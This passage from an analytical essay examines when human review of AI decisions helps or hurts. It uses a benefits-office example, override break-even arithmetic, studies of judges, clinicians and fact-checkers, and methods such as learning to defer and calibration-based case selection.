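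The model also treats h as fixed, although a reviewer who rarely finds an error may lose the skill to recognise one. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this loss. In its model, the more reliable the AI is, the more cases people have to work through themselves to maintain their skill, and radiologists would have to work through more than nine in ten without decisive input from the AI. If the benefits reviewer's h fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the bonus she needed at an error rate of 0.5% would rise from €125 to €200. Duty wouldn't prevent this, since a conscientious reviewer can read every file and still not recognise the errors.

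To test whether duty, liability and reputation are enough to keep reviewers checking, researchers could give salaried caseworkers similar files with error rates of 5% and 0.5%, keep their pay the same, and record which documents they open and how many errors they catch. If they open as many documents at both rates, the economic version is wrong about them. If they open fewer when errors are rare, the researchers could tell half of them that a colleague will trace every missed error back to them. Reviewers who had decided that checking wasn't worth it should then open more documents, while those whose minds wander against their will should improve much less.

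## When does human review reduce the number of wrong decisions?

Human review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. When the AI is wrong once in 200 decisions, she has few errors to correct and many right decisions she could change by mistake, so even occasional mistaken overrides can cancel out her corrections. The underload objection is about the errors she misses and tends to omit the ones she introduces. In experiments, overrides usually make decisions worse when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer, and tend to improve them when the reviewer is better.

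### The break-even condition

The calculation of the reviewer's bonus assumed that she never turns a right decision into a wrong one. Without that assumption, a decision can be wrong after review for two reasons. If the AI is wrong in a share e of its decisions and the reviewer corrects a share h of those, she leaves e(1 − h) uncorrected. If she also changes a share f of the AI's right decisions to wrong ones, her false override rate, she adds (1 − e)f. The share of wrong decisions after review is therefore

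e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without her it would be e, so review helps only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the share of decisions she corrects, and the right side is the share she changes from right to wrong. The table applies this to the benefits office, where the AI gets 50 of 10,000 decisions wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
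| h = 0.9, f = 0.2% | 45 | about 20 | about 25 |
| h = 0.4, f = 0.2% | 20 | about 20 | about 50 |
| h = 0.9, f = 1% | 45 | about 100 | about 105 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If the reviewer catches 40% of errors (h = 0.4) and wrongly overrides 0.2% of correct decisions (f = 0.2%), she reads 10,000 files and leaves the number of wrong decisions about the same. With h = 0.9 and f = 1%, she more than doubles that number, even though she catches nine errors in ten. A false override rate of 1% means spoiling only about two of the 200 decisions she reads each day, but even a reviewer who caught every error would increase the number of wrong decisions if she spoiled more than about one a day.

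A reviewer who reduces the number of wrong decisions now may increase it once the AI improves. Suppose she always corrects 90% of the AI's errors (h) and wrongly overturns 0.2% of its correct decisions (f). If the AI is wrong in 5% of 10,000 decisions, she cuts the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 69. If it is wrong in only 0.05%, she raises the number from five to about 20. She adds more errors than she removes once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.22%. In practice, f would probably fall as the AI improved, because people become more reluctant to object when errors are rare, but h would fall too.

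The office can also test this condition with fairly little work. Review lowers the number of wrong decisions if the reviewer's changes correct errors more often than they make right decisions wrong. To find out whether they do, the office only has to recheck the decisions she changed, which is 65 files for the first reviewer in the table. (Replacing one wrong payment with another leaves the number of wrong decisions the same.) Finding out how many errors she missed takes much more work, because those are among the thousands of decisions she approved.

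### Why a more active reviewer can be a worse one

On the bell-curve model used earlier, the reviewer with h = 0.9 and f = 1% has a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.6, and the one with h = 0.4 and f = 0.2% has a sensitivity of about 2.6. The first reviewer is much better than the second at telling right decisions from wrong ones. She still doubles the number of wrong decisions, while the second breaks even, because she objects too readily. If she used the best criterion for her sensitivity, she would correct about 32 errors instead of 45 and spoil about five right decisions instead of 100, leaving about 24 wrong decisions instead of 105.

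Less able reviewers can barely reduce the number of wrong decisions, even with the best criterion. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 can reduce the 50 wrong decisions to about 49, while one with a d′ of 4 can reduce them to about 17.

Results from a test with many errors can therefore be misleading about how review would affect a highly reliable AI's decisions. In the EduPanel study, about a quarter of the AI ratings were wrong, and experts flagged 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. If each flag had changed the rating, the share of wrong ratings would have fallen from 25% to 21.5%. In the benefits office, a reviewer with the same two rates would turn 50 wrong decisions into more than 1,000.

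An underloaded reviewer who has stopped reading and approves everything wastes her salary and may give false assurance, but claimants get the same decisions the AI would have made alone. Urging her to be more suspicious could leave them worse off. The office needs her to read more carefully, which raises h without raising f. It could also have a colleague confirm each override before it takes effect. If the colleague stopped 90 of the 100 mistaken overrides in the table and let all 45 corrections through, about 15 wrong decisions would remain.

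### When one mistake is worse than another

So far every wrong decision has counted the same. Let a be the harm done by an AI error that stands and b the harm done by a mistaken override. Review then reduces total harm if

e × h × a > (1 − e) × f × b

The reviewer who corrects 45 errors and overturns about 100 right decisions passes this test if an uncorrected error is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a mistaken override. She still more than doubles the number of wrong decisions, but each one she adds is less serious than each one she removes.

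Preventing a rare but grave error can justify many mistaken overrides. Suppose that once in 10,000 decisions the AI wrongly stops a recipient's payments and they lose their home, a harm the office values at €50,000. The reviewer catches half of these errors, but she also sometimes restores a payment that the AI was right to stop, which costs €500 before somebody notices. Per 10,000 decisions, she prevents €25,000 of harm on average, which equals the cost of 50 mistaken overrides. If her time costs €5,000, as in the bonus example, the break-even number falls to 40. Below that number, her review is worthwhile even if nearly all her overrides are mistakes.

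This argument works only if the reviewer's mistakes are of the cheaper kind. A claimant who wrongly loses her payments is just as badly off whether a person or the AI made the mistake. If the reviewer can also stop payments that the AI would have continued, some of her mistaken overrides may cost €50,000 too. Rules that require review only of adverse decisions largely avoid this problem. For example, a medical director in Arizona who reviews proposed denials can mistakenly approve care but cannot deny care that the AI would have approved.

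### Judges who override risk scores

Bail decisions are useful for studying overrides because courts later learn whether a released defendant failed to appear or was rearrested. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant and judges often override it.

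A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to detain more people, which would reduce misconduct even if she had no skill at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 70% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers estimated what they would have done from the outcomes of similar defendants, using the fact that chance largely determines whether a defendant gets a lenient judge or a strict one.

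The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose whom to override no better than chance.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so an inspector could not have told them apart by override rate alone. They also overrode it for defendants who looked similar in the data. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The others gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a violent offence while on release.

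Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires, and most departures by doctors from an atrial fibrillation guideline had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

Some evidence from courts is more favourable to human review. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what it calls the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores in judges' criminal justice decisions. According to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*, judges who saw the scores followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and their rates of both kinds of mistake did not differ significantly from those of judges without scores. That comparison tests whether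 the algorithm helps judges. The trial also suggests that judges improve on the algorithm, because its recommendations alone were less accurate and needlessly harsh.

Overrides can also reduce one injustice while adding another. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research on a sentencing tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Judges often overrode the tool, which reduced this harm along with some of the tool's benefits. But they also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

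None of these algorithms is close to the reliability the objection assumes. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the average misconduct rate was about 16%, so a judge had many chances to improve on the algorithm. Most judges still failed to do so, and would have had far fewer chances with an AI that was wrong 0.5% of the time.

### Are people and AI better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

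People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Adding people lowered performance compared with the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but the combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in two of them. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they spoiled, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people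 who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

A highly reliable AI will usually be more accurate than its reviewer, so the hotel task is probably the closer parallel to the benefits office. It is only a loose parallel, because the hotel AI was wrong more than a quarter of the time. The reviewer might also have information the AI lacks, such as from a phone call with the claimant. She could then be less accurate than the AI overall and still be right in most of the cases where she overrides it.

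The size of the average loss is uncertain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But the newest data point to a loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone.

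AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied greatly between experiments. They tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't establish that dividing the task caused the better results.

### Do overseers correct discriminatory advice?

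Lawmakers also want human oversight to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does. They had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could keep or repay borrowed money. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version used neither attribute.

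Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some had no AI, some had the fair one and some had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had performed well.

They mostly ignored the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

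The advice still had some influence. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

If people override right and wrong advice equally often (h = f), their review helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time (e > 50%). This fits the experiment only roughly, because the experiment compared two systems and did not label each piece of advice as discriminatory or fair. The generic AI was also more accurate on its training data, at about 91% against 85% for the other system. A professional who overrode it to avoid discriminating might have picked an applicant who did worse. Whether she corrected an error depends on whether "wrong" means unfair or inaccurate.

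Gaudeul and colleagues blame algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias. Other hiring experiments have found the opposite. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports research in which people accepted nearly all of the biased advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that both tendencies make decisions worse. Automation bias lowers h, and algorithm aversion raises f. Training that reduces one tendency could easily worsen the other, so an office should find out which one its reviewers have before telling them to trust the AI more or less.

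In follow-up interviews, the professionals asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, so an overseer who recognises that a decision is discriminatory may still approve it.

### How much of the outcome is due to the reviewer?

Engineers have tried to measure how much a person contributes to decisions she shares with a machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define her causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the final decision that remains once we know what the machine advised. If Y is the machine's output and Z the final decision, her responsibility is

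H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The reviewer's responsibility is 0 if she approves everything, because Z can then be predicted exactly from Y, and 1 if the final decision is independent of the machine's output.

Suppose the benefits AI refuses 1,500 of the 10,000 claims and the reviewer's changes are spread evenly over grants and refusals. With h = 0.9, her responsibility score is about 9% if f = 0.2% and about 17% if f = 1%, although she does harm in the second case. If she decided every claim by tossing a coin, her score would be 100%. The score measures her influence, good or bad. It could help a regulator detect review that exists in name only, but a law that required a high score would reward needless overrides.

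Douer and Meyer also calculate how much influence, which they call responsibility, an ideally rational person would have. They assume that she knows how good the machine is, combines its output perfectly with her own information, and weighs the two kinds of mistake as its designers do. In their example of an autonomous weapon, her responsibility drops below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than double hers. If she weighs the mistakes very differently from the designers, she should override the machine more often, even when it is much better than she is at telling targets from non-targets. The same would apply to a benefits reviewer who thinks a wrongful refusal is far worse than an overpayment, if the AI treats them as equal.

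Douer and Meyer warn that people who can contribute very little may lose motivation or interfere more than they should. The underload objection covers only the loss of motivation. People also seem to sense how little they contribute. In the experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the model's theoretical responsibility value predicted both participants' actual influence and how responsible they felt.

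An average over many decisions doesn't show who is to blame for a single one. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose separate measures for single cases of how much the person's own information contributed and how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. A caseworker who approved a wrong refusal after a careful reading could have acted reasonably, even though the claimant would also have been refused without her.

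## How can an AI system pass on only its uncertain cases?

Selective deferral means the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. In the benefits office, the reviewer would read a few hundred doubtful claims instead of all 10,000. She would have far fewer chances to overturn a correct decision, and if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors, she would also find errors much more often. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give content moderation as an existing use. An algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the others.

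### Chow's rule

The idea goes back to machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) describes a machine that could reject a character distorted by poor printing or by noise in the device, giving no answer for it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more.

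Chow's rule is that a machine should decide a case only when its confidence, the probability that its answer is right, reaches a threshold, and should otherwise abstain. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the threshold is 1 − c. Suppose a wrong benefit decision does €50 of harm and having someone read the file costs €0.50. Then c is 0.01 and the threshold is 99%. If the harm were €500, the threshold would be 99.9%.

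*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule gives the best possible trade-off only if the machine's probability estimates are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer. The benefits office could, for example, require more confidence for a refusal than for a grant.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, as if the person who gets the cases were equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

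Learning to defer therefore judges the AI and the person as one system. Let A(x) be the AI's answer to case x, M the person's answer and Y the right answer. Let r(x) be 1 if the AI passes the case on and 0 if it decides. In the version Mozannar and Sontag use, the system's loss is

E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{A(x) ≠ Y} + r(x) · 1{M ≠ Y}]

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over all cases. The loss is simply the share of wrong decisions, where each case counts against whoever decided it. To minimise it, the AI should pass a case on when

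P(M = Y | x) ≥ P(A(x) = Y | x)

In words, it should defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI is.

To see the difference from Chow's rule, take a threshold of 90% and two claims. The first is about a disputed tenancy with contradictory paperwork. The AI has a 70% chance of being right and the reviewer 60%, so the AI should decide, although its confidence is far below the threshold. The other includes payslips in Polish, which the reviewer reads fluently. The AI has a 95% chance of being right and she has 99%, so she should decide, although the AI is above the threshold. (The tenancy claim remains doubtful whoever decides it. The formula only compares the two of them, and the office might do better to ask the claimant for more documents.)

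The same comparison matters for fairness. Madras and colleagues point out that if the person is biased against a group, a less biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the person.

Mozannar and Sontag also argue against training the AI first and adding the deferral rule afterwards. A simple model has limited capacity, so it may do badly if it has to fit every kind of case. If the reviewer handles self-employed claimants almost perfectly, the developers should let the AI ignore them and specialise in everyone else. Training the AI and the deferral rule together makes this possible, but the developers need a record of the reviewer's decisions on cases where the office knows the right answer.

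### Deferral in the benefits office

Suppose the AI passes 500 of the 10,000 claims to the reviewer, and these contain 40 of its 50 errors. Errors then make up 8% of what she reads instead of 0.5%. At 200 files a day, she finishes in two and a half days instead of 50 and sees about 16 wrong decisions a day instead of one.

Suppose also that she corrects 80% of the errors in these files (h = 0.8) and spoils 2% of the right decisions (f = 2%). She corrects 32 errors, misses eight, and spoils about nine of the 460 right decisions. The 9,500 claims that nobody reviewed contain another ten errors, so about 27 wrong decisions remain. If she had reviewed all 10,000 claims at the same rates, about 209 would remain.

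Now suppose the AI's confidence is poorly calibrated, so that it assigns as much confidence to many wrong decisions as to right ones. The 500 claims then contain only 15 of the errors. She corrects 12 and changes about ten right decisions to wrong ones, so about 48 wrong decisions remain, only slightly fewer than the AI would have made alone. If the AI had picked the 500 claims at random, they would have contained two or three errors, and her review would have raised the total to about 58.

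These rates are all assumed for illustration. The figure f = 2% may be optimistic, because the claims the AI finds hard may be hard for the reviewer too. If the AI passes on a claim without showing its answer, she also has to decide it from scratch, and may err more often than someone who only corrects answers that look wrong.

People apply a stricter criterion when targets are rare, and deferral should help with this. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who sets the best criterion catches only about 5% of errors when 0.5% of decisions are wrong, but about 41% when 8% are wrong. This assumes that the deferred claims are no harder for her than the rest.

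### What the threshold determines

The threshold determines how many files the reviewer gets and how common errors are among them. The table assumes that the AI ranks its cases fairly well and that h stays at 0.8 and f at 2%.

| Claims passed on | Errors among them | Share wrong | Days of work | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.5 | about 37 |
| 500 | 40 | 8% | 2.5 | about 27 |
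| 2,000 | 47 | about 2.4% | 10 | about 51 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 50 | about 209 |

When the office raises the number of claims from 500 to 2,000, the reviewer gets 1,500 more files with only seven more errors. She corrects five or six of those errors but changes about 30 correct decisions to wrong ones.

The best threshold follows from the rule for learning to defer. If h and f are the same for every claim, the reviewer is more likely to be right than the AI when the AI's chance of being wrong is above

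f / (h + f)

Here the threshold is a 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%, chance of error, so the AI should pass on every claim where its confidence is below about 97.6%. If the office also counts €0.50 for the reviewer's time and €50 for a wrong decision, the threshold rises to about 3.7%, and the reviewer gets fewer claims.

Fixing a threshold has very different effects from fixing a number of files. With a fixed threshold and correct probabilities, every file the reviewer gets has at least a 2.4% chance of being wrong, however good the AI becomes. A better AI just gives her fewer files. With a quota of 500 files, errors become rarer in her files as the AI improves. If the AI made only five errors in 10,000 decisions, at most 1% of her files could contain one, and she would do more harm than good. A fixed threshold therefore answers the part of the underload objection that depends on rare errors.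 It may still leave her with only a few hours of review a week, and she would need other work for the rest of her time.

### Calibration and ranking

An AI is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. Users can see which answers to doubt when a model's confidence tracks its correctness, as it does for one of the two, but the other model's errors look just like its right answers.

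To pass on the right cases, an AI must rank its decisions so that the wrong ones fall near the bottom, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that reports 99.5% confidence in every benefit decision, and is right 99.5% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but gives the office no way to choose which 500 claims to review. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. In the benefits office, an ideal system would need to pass on only 50 claims, all of them wrongly decided.

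Real systems fall short of this because some claims are ambiguous even to a perfect decision-maker, the model may be too simple, and developers have limited data for setting the threshold. The system can also rank its answers badly by confidence, so that it is confident in some wrong answers and unsure of some right ones.

Developers often improve calibration by rescaling the confidence scores after training, for example by turning every 99% into 95% and every 90% into 80%. But Rabanser and Papernot show that this rarely changes the ranking of decisions by confidence. If the office passes on the 500 least confident decisions, it will pass on the same 500 after rescaling. If it uses a fixed threshold of 97.6%, it will pass on more decisions, because more scores will fall below the threshold. To improve the ranking, developers need methods that add information, such as training several models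 and treating their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

Recent tests of large language models give reasons for caution about both calibration and ranking. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that the models were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. An AI with this pattern would keep hard cases it should pass on and hand over easy ones it would get right.

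*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so an office that buys a more accurate AI can't assume that deferral will work better with it. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones either. But two models scored higher than the human tester on a measure that rewards honest confidence.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems give higher confidence to the answers they get right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had an OpenAI model choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it did settle. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), by contrast, the stated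 confidence of five out of six models was no use in predicting whether they were right, though the task, guessing which answer a teenager had written, was narrow and unusual. Neither task is much like deciding benefit claims, and an AI built for that purpose may calculate its confidence differently from a chatbot that states a percentage, so the office would have to test its own system.

### Confident errors and changed conditions

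In the example, ten errors remain in the 9,500 claims that the AI decided alone. The reviewer cannot correct them, however alert she is. These errors may also share a cause. If the software multiplies weekly incomes by 12 to get annual ones, nothing marks the result as uncertain, and the software will make the same mistake for everyone who is paid weekly.

Confident errors are also hard to count. In a random recheck of 1,000 of the 9,500 claims, the office should expect to find about one error if there are ten in total, and about four if there are 35. The two cases could easily produce the same count by chance, even though deferral roughly halves the number of wrong decisions in the first and barely reduces it in the second.

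A system that ranks its cases well may stop doing so when conditions change. If the government raises the housing allowance in April and nobody updates the AI, it will go on applying the old rate with the same confidence, and none of the new errors will reach the reviewer. Rabanser and Papernot treat such changes as a separate source of loss, which developers have to address in training. The office could also have the system, however confident it is, pass on any claim that looks unlike those in its training data. That would catch an unfamiliar form, but not a familiar claim to which a new rule applies.

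### When the reviewer's accuracy changes

Most methods for learning to defer assume that the person is equally accurate all day. Two groups dropped this assumption in 2026. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne et al., 2026) models a person's accuracy as a function of how many cases she has handled so far. Her accuracy rises at first, as she warms up, and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. The model assumes that only the cases she handles tire her and that she starts each day fresh. The system learns by trial and error when to pass her a case, based on the case and her workload so far, and it keeps her share of the cases between a lower and an upper limit.

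Zhang and colleagues tested this on four sets of images. They averaged accuracy over every way of dividing the cases, from the person deciding all of them to the AI deciding all of them. Their method scored 74.0 on the best-known set, against 71.0 for the best rival, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the others. On the best-known set, they also varied how quickly the person tired. If the system had trained on the person's pattern of fatigue, it led by five points when the person tired quickly and by less than one when the person's accuracy stayed high. Without that training, it led by about four points and two and a half points, respectively. But the people were simulated, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the AI was right only about 65% of the time on that set. One of the fatigue curves did come from real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, though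 other research on mammogram readers has found no such decline.

The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) applies the usual rule, but with the person's chance of being right at that moment. It estimates this chance from her position in the sequence of cases and whether her recent decisions were right, rather than assuming a particular curve. If she has started making mistakes, the AI decides more cases itself.

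Mou and colleagues tested the system with simulated experts on pictures, chest X-rays and social media posts. For the pictures, they modelled the experts on the accuracy curves of three real people who had labelled images. The system was right 93.7% of the time with the simulated expert whose accuracy fell most sharply, compared with 90.4% for ordinary learning to defer. Its advantage was about two points and one point with the other two. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, but each person had given only 200 answers, so the smallest gain could have been due to chance. For the X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the simulated radiologist's decline in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart.

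Withholding the person's recent record lowered performance on the pictures by at most 0.36 percentage points, because the system had already learned when accuracy usually falls. The record mattered more when the person departed from her usual pattern. A system that rarely needs the recent record would suit a benefits office, which may not learn whether a decision was right until an appeal months later. But the office would still need enough past decisions with known answers for the system to learn the pattern, and Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers.

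Both methods are designed mainly for reviewers who get worse as they work, and neither explicitly models how the choice of cases affects the reviewer's judgement. That effect may be important, because Pesenti, Teso and colleagues found in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) that the mix of deferred cases changed how accurately people classified them.

A system like that of Mou and colleagues could make things worse for an underloaded reviewer. If her accuracy fell because she had too little to do, the AI would pass her fewer cases. Errors would probably make up a larger share of those cases, which might help, but she would have even less work. The system also might not detect it if she recovered, because it estimates her accuracy only from the cases it passes on. Mou and colleagues suggest passing on a case now and then just to find out how the person is doing.

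## How well does passing on only uncertain cases work with real reviewers?

Passing on only uncertain cases has worked fairly well with real people, though less well than simulations suggest. In a fact-checking experiment, it produced slightly more correct answers than leaving every case to the AI or every case to people. But clinicians left more illnesses untreated when an AI told them it was leaving the judgement to them. In the largest medical trial, an AI sorted mammograms by risk, and radiologists found more cancers with much less work. A radiologist still read every image, however, so the trial did not test letting the AI decide the easy cases alone.

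### When the AI tells clinicians that it defers

The calculations for the benefits office assumed that the reviewer decides a deferred claim as she would if the office had no AI. Most simulations of deferral assume the same. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states who treat acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and the chronic lung disease COPD. A patient can have any combination of them, so each case requires three separate treatment decisions.

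In an online survey, each clinician judged nine cases based on real patients. They judged the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI scored how likely each of the three conditions was. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the scores. The rest saw only some of them, with a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the others. Jabbour and colleagues knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones (about 11% of all those withheld), because no real system would identify its errors perfectly.

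The table covers only the predictions that this procedure picked out for withholding, nearly all of them wrong.

| | No AI | AI shows these predictions | AI withholds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who got the treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed ones. Accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which could be due to chance, but missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in this illness a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one.

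They offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily than the one without. Similarly, a benefits reviewer might give a claimant's tenancy too little thought if the AI approved the income and household but left the tenancy to her. The second explanation applies only if the AI withholds part of its answer. In an earlier conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people saw either the AI's whole answer or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong advice.

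The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians might also have been more hurried when they reached the cases with AI. But needless treatments did not fall below 40%, as they should have if clinicians had simply ticked fewer treatments.

Experience with decision-support tools may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one before, missed treatments rose by two percentage points, compared with 13 points among the other 181. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

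These results matter for the rule that an AI should pass on a case when the person is at least as likely to be right. Suppose clinicians are right 62% of the time when working without AI, but only 55% of the time when they know that the AI has deferred. If developers use the first figure, the system will pass on a case in which the AI has a 58% chance of being right, lowering the chance of a right decision by three percentage points. Developers should therefore measure how accurate people are when they know that the AI has passed on the case.

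Deferral was still clearly worthwhile in this experiment, because the AI was right on only about 11% of the withheld predictions. But this is a best case, because a real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong and would withhold many more that could have helped.

### Who should check which facts?

Agarwal and colleagues studied how best to divide work between people and an AI, including what the AI should tell the people. In July 2024, they paid 1,501 people in the United States to judge 30 statements each as true or false. The statements came from Wikipedia material, and about 65% were true. Participants saw an estimate, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, of the probability that each statement was true. They could search the web and earned more for correct answers.

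Call the AI's estimate x. Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the estimate x. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), provided its estimates are well calibrated. It should therefore pass a statement to a person only if

V(x) ≥ max(x, 1 − x)

When the AI's estimate x was 50%, the AI did no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time, so a person should decide. When the estimate was 81%, people were right about 78% of the time and would have done better to agree with the AI. People were more accurate than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. Learning to defer makes the same comparison, except that here V(x) measures how well people decide after seeing the AI's estimate.

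Agarwal and colleagues call V a sufficient statistic because, under their main assumption, a designer needs to know nothing else about how people behave. They assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words it or on which other statements the AI handles alone. If that is right, one experiment is enough to predict how well any division of labour will work.

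They then tested the predictions on 2,000 other people, who judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table also shows the AI's accuracy if it decides everything.

| Who decides? | Right answers |
|---|---|
| AI when confident; otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people who don't see its estimate for the statement | 74.7% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
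| People decide everything and see one of three estimates (low, middling or high) | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |

The predictions from the first experiment were all within 1.6 percentage points of these results. They were furthest off for people without the AI's help, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for people.

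The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and pass the rest to people. This beat having people decide everything with the AI's help by 2.6 points and took less than half as much of their time. Showing people the AI's estimates for the statements they received made no significant difference. An office with a similar task could therefore hide the AI's answers on those cases with little loss, and reviewers would have to form their own views.

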